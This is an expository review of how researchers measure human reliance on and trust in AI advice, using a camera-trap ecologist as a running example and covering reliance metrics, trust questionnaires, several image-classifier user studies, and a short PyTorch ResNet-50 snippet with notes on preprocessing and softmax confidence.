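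Neither rate means much on its own. Someone who always switches has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never switches has a RAIR of 0 and an RSR of 1. Someone who switches at random in 70% of disagreements can expect a RAIR of 0.70 and an RSR of 0.30. The rates add up to 1 in all three cases, so a sum above 1 suggests that a person can tell right advice from wrong. The ecologist's sum is 1.10, only slightly above what random switching would produce. Ibrahim and colleagues note that some researchers add the two components of appropriate reliance, others take their ratio, and others, like Schemmer and colleagues, keep them separate.

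Adding RAIR and RSR changes how one reads Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI. About half of them also saw which words had influenced the AI. Among those who did not, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%. This means they switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, so they barely told the two apart and mostly kept their first answers. The paper, however, interprets the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

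With explanations, people switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.5% of the time. This gap was wider than without explanations, which fits the paper's conclusion that explanations did more than make people accept more advice. However, the increase in switching to right advice (RAIR) was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). Accuracy with advice was 53.9% without explanations and 56.3% with them, and neither group did significantly better than its members had alone.

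The experiment also shows a practical problem with RSR, which can only be measured when the system makes mistakes. An accurate model makes few, so researchers often have to add more. The AI in this study was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time. A participant who decided that its advice was useless would have been correct about those 16 reviews, but not about the AI in general. Even with the added mistakes, each person received wrong advice on only eight reviews. If people were right at first on about half of these, each person's RSR depended on about four decisions, and changing one would have moved it by about 25 percentage points.

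### Following the model at the right rate

In the ecologist's 30 disagreements with the model, the model is right 20 times and she is right 10 times. If she matches her reliance to its accuracy by following it in a random two thirds of these cases, she can expect to be right on 13.3 of the 20 photographs where the model is right and on 3.3 of the 10 where she is. With the 60 that both got right, that comes to about 77 correct labels, compared with 80 if she always followed the model.

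The rule for random errors from the previous section applies here too: if she cannot tell which labels are wrong, she does best by always following the more accurate source. If p is the share of disagreements in which she switches, her expected score is

60 + 20p + 10(1 − p) = 70 + 10p

Her score rises steadily from 70 when she never switches to 80 when she always does.

### Relying too much and relying in the wrong cases

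The usual definitions can also lead to contradictory conclusions about the same person. The ecologist in the previous section labelled 890 of 1,000 photographs correctly and the model labelled 900 correctly, so she seems to have relied on it too little. But she accepted 60 wrong labels and rejected only 50 right ones, so most of her 110 mistakes came from overreliance.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in published studies and proposed a way to resolve it. They distinguish following the system too often or too rarely overall from following it in the wrong cases. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the system's answer when it differs from the person's own first answer. In the 100-photograph example, the ecologist's reliance level is 26/30, or 0.87.

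They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who sees the photograph and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right in such a case, and picks the better one. To work out what this ideal decision-maker would do, we need to know more about the photographs. Suppose 18 of the disagreements are on ordinary woodland photographs, where the model is right 17 times. The other 12 are on unfamiliar photographs from a new camera on the heath, where it is right only 3 times. The framework then uses four scores:

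- The baseline, R₀, is the best score from always following the same source. The ecologist alone scores 70 and the model alone scores 80, so the baseline is 80.
- The benchmark, R, is the ideal decision-maker's score. Following the model in the woodland and the ecologist on the heath gives 60 + 17 + 9 = 86.
- The mis-reliant benchmark, Rᵐ, is the best possible score for someone with the ecologist's reliance level. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the model 26 times would do so for all 18 woodland photographs and 8 of the heath ones. The expected score is 60 + 17 + 2 + 3 = 82.
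- The behavioural score, B, is what the ecologist actually achieved, 80.

She scored six points less than the benchmark. Four of those points come from her reliance level (86 − 82), and two come from choosing the wrong cases (82 − 80). Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the largest possible gain over the baseline, which is 86 − 80 = 6:

Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀) = 4/6 ≈ 0.67

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀) = 2/6 ≈ 0.33

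The two add up to 1, which means she achieved none of the improvement possible from combining her judgement with the model's. The ideal decision-maker follows the model in 18 of the 30 disagreements, a reliance level of 0.60. The ecologist's level is higher, so she over-relies as Guo and colleagues define the term, which describes a tendency over many decisions rather than a single mistake.

She can recover the four points only by giving up the right switches, the ones on the heath. If she instead took back 8 of her 26 switches at random, she would on average undo more good ones than bad ones, and her expected score would fall from 80 to about 77.

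Measuring losses in points also shows when a wrong reliance level does little harm. If the ecologist and the model were equally likely to be right in every disagreement, she could expect the same score whether she always followed the model or never did. The points can also reflect how serious each error is, for instance by deducting more for missing a rare cat than for opening an empty photograph.

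Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Together they did better than either alone, though still well below the benchmark. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it more than the ideal decision-maker would, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, so changing how much people trusted it overall would not have helped much.

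The second experiment, by Lai and Tan, used fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that they would have done better in every condition by always following it. Even the ideal decision-maker gained very little from the human answers, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together. People who saw the AI's accuracy and people who saw highlighted words had similar reliance losses, but the first group had a smaller discrimination loss. That group's higher accuracy therefore came from choosing better when to accept the AI's advice, not from a better overall rate of acceptance.

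The framework's weak point is its benchmark, which depends on someone's decision about which cases are alike. If every photograph is treated as unique, the ideal decision-maker can learn from the data which answer was right for each one, and scores 90. The ecologist then loses six points for reliance and four for discrimination, instead of four and two. Guo and colleagues treat a benchmark calculated this way as an upper bound, and get a lower bound by grouping similar cases. They used the upper bound for the three reanalyses and report that the lower bound also supported their conclusions.

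### When the answer is a number

Sometimes a person can follow advice partway. Suppose the ecologist counts 40 deer in an aerial photograph, the model counts 60, and she changes her answer to 55. Researchers measure this movement with the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Hers is (55 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the model, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted its answer. The weight is undefined when the first answer and the advice are the same, because the denominator is zero.

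Like the switch fraction, the weight of advice does not depend on the correct answer. If there were 45 deer, the ecologist moved too far toward the advice, and her final estimate was less accurate than her first. If there were 58, she did not move far enough. To judge her reliance, a researcher would have to compare her weights with those that would have brought her estimates closest to the true counts.

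### The effect of asking first

The two-step design may change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Outside an experiment, the ecologist would probably see the model's label as soon as she opened a photograph. Having to answer first makes her look carefully and gives her an opinion to defend. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes an experiment in which Buçinca and colleagues had people answer first as one of several ways to reduce overreliance. If answering first does reduce overreliance, a study that requires it of everyone may underestimate how much people overrely in ordinary use.

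The evidence is mixed on whether answering before seeing the AI's prediction makes a difference. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction with the question, while others made their own prediction first (the two-step design). The original study found no clear difference in accuracy or in the rates of several kinds of error. Answering first may matter more in some tasks than in others, but a researcher who uses only the two-step design cannot test this.

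The two-step measures also leave out what happens when the person's first answer matches the system's. Suppose the ecologist marks a photograph "empty" without much conviction, and the model gives the same wrong answer. She keeps her answer and moves on, though without the model she might have checked the next frame and found a fox. Because the two answers matched, the case does not count towards RAIR or RSR. Schemmer and colleagues did ask people how confident they were before and after the advice, which can reveal some of this effect, but the two rates do not use those ratings.

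Averages over many people can also hide differences between them. A study by He and colleagues gave 249 people logic questions and tested a tutorial that showed them their mistakes. Those who had overrated their performance then relied on the AI more appropriately. Those who had underrated themselves did significantly worse, perhaps because the tutorial convinced them they were better than the AI. An average over both groups could have shown little change.

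### Comparing trust with what the system can do

The measures so far describe reliance, but many studies try to measure whether trust itself is calibrated. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviews 96 publications that tried to calibrate people's trust, and concludes that the choice of measure often limits what such a study can show.

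Researchers most commonly gave people either a more reliable or a less reliable system and checked whether the more reliable one received higher trust ratings. Higher ratings show that people noticed a difference, but not that they trusted either system the right amount, since they could overtrust both. Wischnewski and colleagues advise researchers to avoid such relative measures.

Other studies calculated the correlation between trust and reliability. This method uses more than two levels of reliability, but it can still miss a constant error. Suppose the ecologist expects three models to be right on 80%, 90% and 100% of her photographs, and the true figures are 60%, 70% and 80%. The correlation is perfect, although she overestimates every model by 20 percentage points. Merritt and colleagues measured how much people's trust changed when a system's reliability changed, and warned that people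 with very responsive trust might overreact.

A third group, 18 of the 96 papers, compared people's behaviour with an ideal. This can show whether people rely on a system too much or too little, but not why. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that people may hand more work to a machine because they want less to do. They recommend combining behavioural measures with established questionnaires.

The study conditions also limit how far the results apply to ordinary use. Wischnewski and colleagues found 40 online and 61 laboratory studies, but no field studies. Few of the studies recruited experts, even for tasks that needed them, and participants usually had little to lose.

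Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) recorded doctors' trust after every case and compared it with what the doctor did next, which improves on a single questionnaire at the end. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These rates include only cases in which the doctor and the AI initially disagreed.

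The researchers did not assign these levels of trust at random, so trust may not have caused the doctors to accept more of the AI's mistakes. A doctor who found the cases difficult might have both trusted the AI more and accepted more of its mistakes. The doctors also learned the correct diagnosis after every case, which few users of an image classifier do. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the interactions alone but could not accurately predict when it was high or low.

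### When nobody checks the answers

None of the two-step measures applies when the ecologist never opens the photographs. If she deletes everything the model marks "empty", she has no first answer to compare with its label and makes no decision about individual pictures. The overall score does not show whether she looked at the photographs. In the example, she would have got 80 right if she had accepted all 100 labels without looking, the same score she reached by examining every photograph and considering the model's advice.

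Wischnewski and colleagues distinguish between cooperation, where a person can accept or reject each suggestion, and delegation, where the system does the work alone. They say overtrust is harder to measure in delegation, where researchers can at most observe when people take back control. They describe an experiment by Jensen and colleagues that partly solves this problem. Participants searched a set of images for dangerous vehicles and could inspect each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. The researchers rewarded speed as well as accuracy and calculated how many images it was best to hand over. In one condition, leaving 18 images to the aid counted as overtrust and leaving only 10 counted as undertrust.

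*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring delegation continuously. In its game, a person and a robot called Otto sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt, and the person can change Otto's share of the work at any time. Otto can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the pieces in time, depending on the round. Every 20 pieces, the game pauses and the person reports how much they trust Otto. Trust, reliance and capability would then all be on scales with a true zero, so researchers could compare them as ratios.

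The paper is a plan for a study of about 100 people and reports no results. Goroza and colleagues also designed Otto so that it may sort a piece too late but never wrongly. The game can therefore test whether people hand over a suitable amount of work, but not whether they would notice a wrong answer.

A researcher could record which photographs the ecologist opens, then ask her to label a random sample of the ones she didn't open. If the sample resembled the 100 photographs in the example, she would correctly label about half of those the model got wrong, so she could have caught those errors by opening the photographs.

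## What do people say and do when working with an image classifier?

A record of which photographs the ecologist opens shows how she uses her model, but not how much she trusts it. To measure trust, researchers usually give people a questionnaire or ask them to estimate how often the system is right. Several studies have done this with people who work with image classifiers, and some also looked at whether people accepted the classifier's answers.

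### Trust questionnaires

The questionnaire researchers use most often is one that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. It has 12 statements, such as "the system is dependable", which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven statements express trust and five express distrust. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers who study AI often change the wording, for example from "the system" to "the AI", but rarely check that the new version still works.

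Researchers also score the questionnaire in two ways. Jian and colleagues found that trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with a correlation of about −0.95, and treated them as two ends of one scale. Researchers who agree with them reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 2 becomes a 6, and average all 12 ratings. Others calculate separate averages for trust and distrust.

A single score can hide important differences. Suppose one ecologist has barely used her model and rates every statement 2, because she has little reason yet to trust or distrust it. Another has used hers for a year and knows it is excellent by day and poor at night, so she rates the trust statements 5 and the distrust statements 6. Their single scores are almost the same, 3.67 and 3.75, although only the second ecologist knows when to be careful.

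Scharowski and colleagues recruited 1,485 people in the United States to find out which way of scoring Jian's questionnaire fits people's answers. Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. In one video the AI performed well, and in the other it failed. The failing chatbot claimed, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, they filled in the questionnaire.

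The researchers then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether the correlations between people's answers fit a proposed set of underlying attitudes. A model with a single attitude fitted poorly, and one with separate attitudes of trust and distrust fitted better but still missed one of the researchers' three thresholds for good fit. Trust and distrust had a correlation of −0.70, well short of the −1 that would make them exact opposites. The researchers therefore advise reporting trust and distrust separately and never combining them.

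Trust and distrust may appear to be separate attitudes partly because of how the items are worded. People sometimes misread negative statements, so the five distrust items could group together just because they are negative. Scharowski and colleagues accept this possibility but think theory justifies the distinction. They also found that people's positive feelings correlated more strongly with trust (0.41) than with distrust (−0.17).

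Both scores clearly separated the good systems from the bad ones. Average trust was 4.57 for the chatbot that answered correctly and 2.00 for the one that did not, and the results for the cars were similar. But the ratings do not show whether people trusted the good chatbot enough, because trust and accuracy are on different scales. Participants only watched recordings, so the study could not test whether people who give a system a high score go on to rely on it.

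Researchers have written newer questionnaires for AI. Hoffman and colleagues designed one for AI in general, and the Situational Trust Scale has eight statements about a person's trust in an AI system in a particular situation. In the video study, scores on this scale had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on Jian's questionnaire, so the two largely measured the same differences. Even so, Scharowski and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet validated a questionnaire specifically for trust in AI.

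### Estimates of accuracy

Researchers can compare a user's estimate of a system's accuracy directly with its actual accuracy. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) collected such estimates from 107 online workers. The workers believed they were reviewing an AI system that found human faces in photographs, but the researchers had prepared its answers by hand so that exactly 80% were right.

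The workers went through three rounds of 30 photographs. Some only marked each answer as right or wrong, while others also corrected the mistakes by deleting or drawing boxes around faces. After each round, they estimated the system's accuracy without counting its mistakes. Their average estimate was lower after the third round than after the first, although the accuracy had not changed, so at least one of those averages was wrong.

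The researchers had excluded anyone who correctly judged fewer than 75% of the system's right answers or fewer than 75% of its errors, so the remaining workers could usually tell whether an answer was right. Their impression of the system's overall accuracy still drifted, which overlooked mistakes alone don't explain. An ecologist who reviews 90 labels would judge accuracy better by counting the wrong ones than by relying on an overall impression.

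Honeycutt and colleagues suspected that correcting a system's mistakes makes them more memorable and so lowers people's opinion of the system. They conclude that this kind of feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but their experiment only partly supports this. People who corrected boxes were more inclined than the others to think the system had got worse, but they did not give significantly lower estimates of its accuracy or agree significantly less with three statements about trust. An earlier study by the same team did find lower trust and lower estimates, but the new experiment reuses some of that study's data, so it is not an independent test.

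In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, a text classifier sorted passages from history and computer science textbooks, again with 80% accuracy. This time the estimates rose from round to round. The researchers suggest that people are harsher when a mistake is a matter of fact, such as a missed face, than when they are also judging something subjective, such as which words best reveal a passage's topic. That may be right, but the tasks differed in other ways too. For instance, the text experiments had half as many items per round and showed people which words had influenced the classifier.

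### Keeping and replacing labels

In *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021) recorded both trust and behaviour. Their 74 participants, mostly university students, looked at 160 photographs with a classifier built on AlexNet, a pretrained model from 2012. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier labelled half of them correctly. They also cropped and blurred half of the photographs, which made the labels harder to check.

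For each photograph, participants saw the classifier's label and used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate it was and how much they trusted the classifier. They then kept the label or replaced it with their own. The table shows the averages.

| Photograph | Classifier's label | Trust in the classifier | Rated accuracy of the label | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Right | 72 | 92 | 87% |
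| Blurred | Right | 51 | 59 | 60% |
| Blurred | Wrong | 36 | 34 | 31% |
| Clear | Wrong | 24 | 10 | 7% |

Across clear and blurred photographs, participants kept about 19% of the wrong labels (overreliance in the traditional sense) and replaced about 26% of the correct ones (underreliance in the same sense). By this measure, they were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. Some of the rejections may have been harmless, since changing "beagle" to "dog" would also count as replacing a correct label.

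The results for clear photographs are weak evidence of reliance, because participants could see the object for themselves and did not give an answer before they saw the label. Someone who kept the label "bicycle" may simply have recognised a bicycle. Participants had more reason to depend on the classifier when the photographs were blurred. They kept right labels about twice as often as wrong ones, which suggests that they could still partly tell right labels from wrong ones. But they also found the blurred photographs with right labels more familiar than those with wrong labels, which Ingram and colleagues acknowledge may explain part of the result.

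The trust ratings are harder to interpret. The researchers told participants to rate their trust in the classifier over the whole experiment, not their opinion of the latest label. Yet the average rating was 72 after a right label on a clear photograph and 24 after a wrong one. Because the photographs came in random order, participants had on average seen the same mix of right and wrong labels beforehand in both cases. The difference must therefore have come mostly from the label they had just seen.

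The study's design may have encouraged this, because the trust slider reset to 50 after every photograph and participants used it right after rating the label's accuracy. An ecologist who rates her trust in the model at "24 out of 100" after it calls a deer a bicycle may be expressing annoyance at that answer more than a settled view of the model.

Acceptance rates are better evidence of calibrated trust than trust ratings, because one can compare each decision with the correct answer. Participants' average trust rating across all the photographs was 46, close to the classifier's accuracy of 50%, but this does not make their trust well calibrated, since a rating of 50 is not a prediction that half of the labels will be right.

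Ingram and colleagues also tested whether showing people the classifier's confidence made a difference. Each participant used four versions of the software, with 40 photographs in each. One version didn't show confidence. The other three showed it as a coloured label (red, yellow or green), a percentage, or a bar chart of the five most likely labels.

Average trust was 44.7 without confidence information and between 45.3 and 47.5 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants kept between 45% and 47% of the labels in every version. A statistical test found a small overall effect on acceptance, but no two versions differed significantly. Showing confidence did not help participants tell right labels from wrong ones. Even so, 93% of them preferred a version that showed it.

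The researchers predicted that the displays would "improve" trust, meaning raise it, but higher trust in a classifier that is wrong half the time is not necessarily an improvement. They suggest that the classifier's low reliability may have hidden any benefit of the displays. Participants also lost nothing by accepting a wrong label, so they may have behaved differently from people with something at stake.

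### One mistake in fourteen pictures

People may also care about which mistakes a classifier makes, and when. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (2025), Freel, Pias and colleagues studied this with 364 people recruited online. Each imagined being either a military operator looking for threats or a social media moderator protecting teenagers from harmful content. They saw 14 images with labels from a partly simulated classifier, said whether they agreed with each label, and then learned the correct answer.

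The classifier made at most one mistake, always a false alarm in which it labelled something harmless as dangerous. The mistake was severe for some participants and mild for others, as judged by a separate group of 117 people. The mistake came on the first image, the last, or at a random point in between. At the end, participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on a series of statements.

When the mistake was severe, average trust was 2.72 if it came last, 2.98 if it came first and 3.05 if it came at a random point. When the mistake was mild, trust stayed between 3.24 and 3.30, about the same as in some of the groups that saw no mistake. One participant explained, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

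Freel and colleagues conclude that severe mistakes late in an interaction damage trust most, especially in a military setting. Their evidence for the effect of timing is suggestive but thin. A severe mistake lowered trust more at the end than at the beginning, but the researchers don't list this difference as significant. When they left out the groups that saw no mistakes, the effect of timing was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the combined effect of timing and severity was not (p = 0.08). They also report that severity explains about 4% of the variation in trust not due to other factors, but the effect may be smaller, because their test statistic implies about 1%.

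The claim about military settings is weaker still. The researchers found significant differences between some of the military groups and none between the social media groups. This does not show that the two settings differ, because an effect of similar size can reach significance in one setting and narrowly miss it in the other. When tested directly, the combined effect of severity and timing showed no sign of depending on the setting (p = 0.58).

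This experiment shows how mistakes change the level of trust, but not whether that level was right. Everyone who saw a mistake used a classifier that classified 13 of 14 images correctly, so differences in accuracy cannot explain their different ratings. But a person could reasonably care more about a severe mistake than a mild one. If the ecologist trusts her model not to miss a rare cat, one missed cat matters more than several ferns labelled as deer.

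Participants also could not have learned much about the classifier from 14 images. Even 14 correct answers would not have justified great trust in it, because a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time would get all 14 right in about 23% of such tests (0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.23).

The questionnaire included statements that the AI would act in the user's best interest and that it was interested in understanding their needs. Someone who knows that an image classifier has no interests might disagree with both statements and get a lower trust score, even if they think its labels are excellent.

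### How birdwatchers check an app

People who use a classifier in their own time may behave differently from people in an experiment. *Humans, AI, and Context* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 regular users of Merlin, a free phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. Some knew a lot about birds and others very little.

Nearly all of them trusted the app, and most thought it was right nine or ten times out of ten. They based their trust on their own experience with it and on the reputation of its developer, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. One person assumed that an app with so many users must be accurate.

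The users' high estimates may well have been about right. One of Merlin's developers said in 2016 that the app was about 90% accurate on good photographs. But that was an informal remark about an old version, and the users were also thinking of poor photographs and sound recordings. Their estimates are therefore consistent with calibrated trust but do not show that the users had it.

Many users trusted the app but did not accept every answer. They were more sceptical when it named a bird that was rare in the area, or when the bird was one of the small brown species that even experts confuse. Some compared their photograph with the app's reference pictures. When the app identified a bird by its song, some tried to see the bird as well, and others asked more experienced birdwatchers. One user never added a bird to a personal record from a sound identification alone.

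This is close to what Lee and See call specificity. The users trusted Merlin in general, but how much they relied on it depended on the bird and the evidence. Someone who measured only their general trust might have expected them to accept far more of its answers than they did.

Users who knew little about birds often could not check the app's answers. One said, "As far as I know, it's been perfect", but admitted not knowing enough to notice mistakes. Another pointed out that they couldn't detect a wrong answer about a bird they couldn't see. For these users, a long run of apparently correct answers was weak evidence that the app was accurate, because a wrong answer would have looked the same as a right one. An ecologist is in the same position when her model names a beetle she has never studied.

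Kim and colleagues also asked what users would do if more were at stake, for instance if they had taken a sick bird to a vet who could not identify it. Some would have tried Merlin and checked its answer carefully. Others doubted it would work, because its training pictures probably included few sick birds. A few said they would choose the app because it was familiar or easy to use. The researchers therefore list ease of use among the factors that influence trust, but these users were explaining why they would pick the app over a field guide or a web search. They did not say its convenience made it seem more accurate.

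All the participants were active users, so the study left out people who had tried Merlin and given up on it. The study also relied on what people said about their own habits, and a birdwatcher who says she checks every unusual bird may have forgotten the times she didn't.

### Trust compared with behaviour

The four vision studies differ in what they can show about calibration.

| Study | What people said | What they did | System's actual accuracy | What the study can show |
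|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingram and colleagues | Rated their trust after every label | Kept or replaced each label | 50% | Whether people kept right labels and replaced wrong ones |
| Freel and colleagues | Rated their trust at the end | Agreed or disagreed with each label, but the main results cover only trust | 13 or 14 out of 14 | How mistakes changed the level of trust |
| Kim and colleagues | Described their trust in interviews | Described how they checked answers | Known only roughly | How users explain their trust and reliance |
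| Honeycutt and colleagues | Estimated accuracy after each round and rated their trust at the end | Marked or corrected answers | 80% | Whether beliefs about accuracy matched the facts |

Only the experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues can directly test calibration as McGuirl and Sarter define it, by comparing participants' estimates of the system's performance with its actual performance. But the participants reviewed the system's answers without depending on them, so the experiment cannot show whether a wrong estimate would have led them to rely on the system too much.

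Only Ingram and colleagues measured trust and acceptance in the same study. The two generally rose and fell together, but not by the same amount. On clear photographs, the share of labels that people kept was 80 percentage points lower when the label was wrong, while their trust rating was only 48 points lower. When the classifier called a rowboat a speedboat, for example, most people replaced the label but still gave the classifier a fairly high trust rating. They may have thought a classifier that came so close was still worth using.

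The same study suggests that people can be trusting without being careless. Before or after the task, participants filled in a questionnaire about how readily they trust machines in general. Those with higher scores tended to trust the classifier slightly more, even when it was wrong. They also kept more of its correct labels, but not more of its wrong ones. These correlations were weak, and participants could check many of the labels by eye, so the result may not hold when mistakes are hard to see.

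In all four studies, people dealt with one answer at a time. Someone who runs a classifier on 40,000 photographs and opens only the resulting spreadsheet doesn't see the pictures and so can't compare the answers with them. The participants' ability to reject wrong answers is therefore weak evidence of how many such a user would catch.

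## What does running a pretrained vision model in a few lines of code leave unchecked?

The program that fills such a spreadsheet can be very short. The nine lines of Python below load a pretrained classifier, prepare one photograph and print a label with a confidence score. They are based on the official example in *Models and pre-trained weights*, PyTorch's documentation for TorchVision, a widely used free library of vision models.

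```python
from torchvision.models import resnet50, ResNet50_Weights
from torchvision.io import decode_image

weights = ResNet50_Weights.DEFAULT
net = resnet50(weights=weights).eval()
prepare = weights.transforms()

photo = decode_image("heath_0412.jpg")
scores = net(prepare(photo).unsqueeze(0)).softmax(dim=1)[0]
best = scores.argmax().item()
print(weights.meta["categories"][best], round(scores[best].item(), 2))
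```

The first two lines import the tools, and the third chooses a set of weights. The fourth builds a ResNet-50 network and loads its 25.6 million weights from a file of about 98 MB, which the library downloads the first time. It also calls `.eval()` to switch the model from training to ordinary use. The fifth line gets the image preparation steps that go with the chosen weights.

The rest of the program handles the photograph. `decode_image` reads the file, and `prepare(photo)` resizes and crops the picture and rescales its colour values. `unsqueeze(0)` then turns it into a batch of one, because the model takes its input in batches. The model returns 1,000 raw scores, one for each category in its training data, and `softmax` converts them into positive numbers that add up to one. `argmax` finds the position of the largest number, and the last line prints the category at that position and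 its score.

The program stops with an error message if the ecologist mistypes the file name, but it prints a wrong label without warning because no line of the code checks whether the label is correct.

### Preparing the image

A set of weights works well only on images prepared in the right way. PyTorch warns that there is no standard procedure for this, and that the steps can differ even between versions of the same model's weights. The wrong steps may lower accuracy or produce incorrect outputs, so TorchVision packages the right ones with the weights. Mistakes are more likely when the ecologist writes her own steps or copies them from code for another model. If she forgets to rescale the colour values or swaps the red and blue channels, the model still returns a label, because the numbers it receives are in the expected arrangement.

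Leaving out `.eval()` causes no error message either. The model then stays in training mode, in which a component called batch normalisation adjusts its calculations to the pictures in the current batch, so the label for one photograph can depend on which others the ecologist processes with it.

Even the correct preprocessing steps can remove the animal. For the default weights of PyTorch's *resnet50*, they resize the photograph's shorter side to 232 pixels, then crop to the central 224 by 224 pixels. A photograph with sides in the ratio 4:3 shrinks to about 309 by 232 pixels, so the crop discards about 30% of it, mostly from the left and right, and may cut out a fox at the edge of the frame. Resizing also removes most of the detail in small animals. In a photograph 3,000 pixels high, an animal 100 pixels tall shrinks to about 8 pixels.

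### A list without the right answer

ResNet-50's 1,000 categories come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare classifiers. The categories include tench and goldfish but not deer, and none is for an empty photograph. If the ecologist gives the program a picture of a deer, it will print the name of something else, perhaps an antelope.

The confidence score does not necessarily give the mistake away. Softmax calculates the score for category i from the raw scores z:

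score_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Suppose a model has only three categories, badger, fox and wild boar, and gives them raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax takes the exponential of each score (54.6, 2.7 and 1) and divides it by their total, 58.3, which gives 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Softmax scores always sum to one before rounding, even if the animal belongs to none of the categories, so the program would print "badger 0.94" for a photo of a deer that got these raw scores.

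A score of 0.94 therefore means that the model rated badger as a much better fit than fox or wild boar. Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, so −6, −9 and −10 would also give 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The printed score would not show that all three raw scores were unusually low. *Pretrained Models*, a tutorial on TorchVision, advises readers to use softmax scores to rank categories but not to assume that the scores are calibrated probabilities. It also warns that a detector can miss an unfamiliar object or confuse it with a known category.

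Vision-language models let the user write the list of categories. The best known is CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and texts. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains how CLIP classifies a photograph. The software puts each category name into a phrase such as "a photo of a badger" and calculates how similar the phrase is to the image. It then divides the similarities by a small constant, 0.01 in the paper's experiments, and applies softmax.

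The division turns small differences into large ones. Similarities of 0.24, 0.21 and 0.20 become 24, 21 and 20, which again give scores of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. If the ecologist adds "an empty forest" to her list and its similarity is 0.25, the score for badger falls from 0.94 to 0.26, although the photograph has not changed.

Dong and colleagues used various measures of confidence to try to separate CLIP's right answers from its wrong ones on 17 datasets. On a set of flower photographs, CLIP was right 67% of the time. A threshold on its highest raw score that kept 95% of the right answers also kept 82% of the wrong ones. The softmax score often worked better than more elaborate measures, but they still found it inadequate and added a comparison with labelled example images.

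### Accuracy and confidence on unfamiliar images

Even when the right category is on the list, a model can be less accurate on photographs unlike those in its training set, as the camera-trap results earlier showed. Studies from 2017 onwards usually found that the networks of the time were overconfident on familiar images and more so on unfamiliar ones. Their confidence fell less than their accuracy, so the scores did not fully reflect the problem.

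Recent results are more mixed. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older models (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on 97 shifted versions of the collection. Other researchers had made 95 of these by applying 19 kinds of damage, such as blur and artificial fog, at five levels of severity. The other two were ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected by the original procedure, and ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs.

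On ordinary ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt was more accurate than the Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a larger calibration error (0.094 against 0.038). The newer models' confidence scores were mostly too low. If all of ConvNeXt's calibration error came from scores that were too low, its average score was about 0.77, although 86% of its answers were right.

This underconfidence can make a model look better calibrated on shifted images. Suppose its accuracy falls from 86% to 72% while its average score falls only from 0.77 to 0.71. The gap between them shrinks from nine percentage points to one, although the model now makes twice as many mistakes. Hekler and colleagues found this pattern on ImageNet-V2, where the calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. The newer models also held up better on ImageNet-A, but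 that comparison is unfair to ResNet because the photographs in ImageNet-A were chosen from those a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

In *TrustMix*, Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026) found that severe damage to the images raised the calibration error of an older network, WideResNet, from 0.063 to 0.288 on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs in 100 categories. The same treatment lowered the error of TorchVision's Vision Transformer on ImageNet from 0.058 to 0.028, even though its answers became much worse. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct categories fell from about 0.43 to 0.04, as calculated from the paper's log-likelihood figures.

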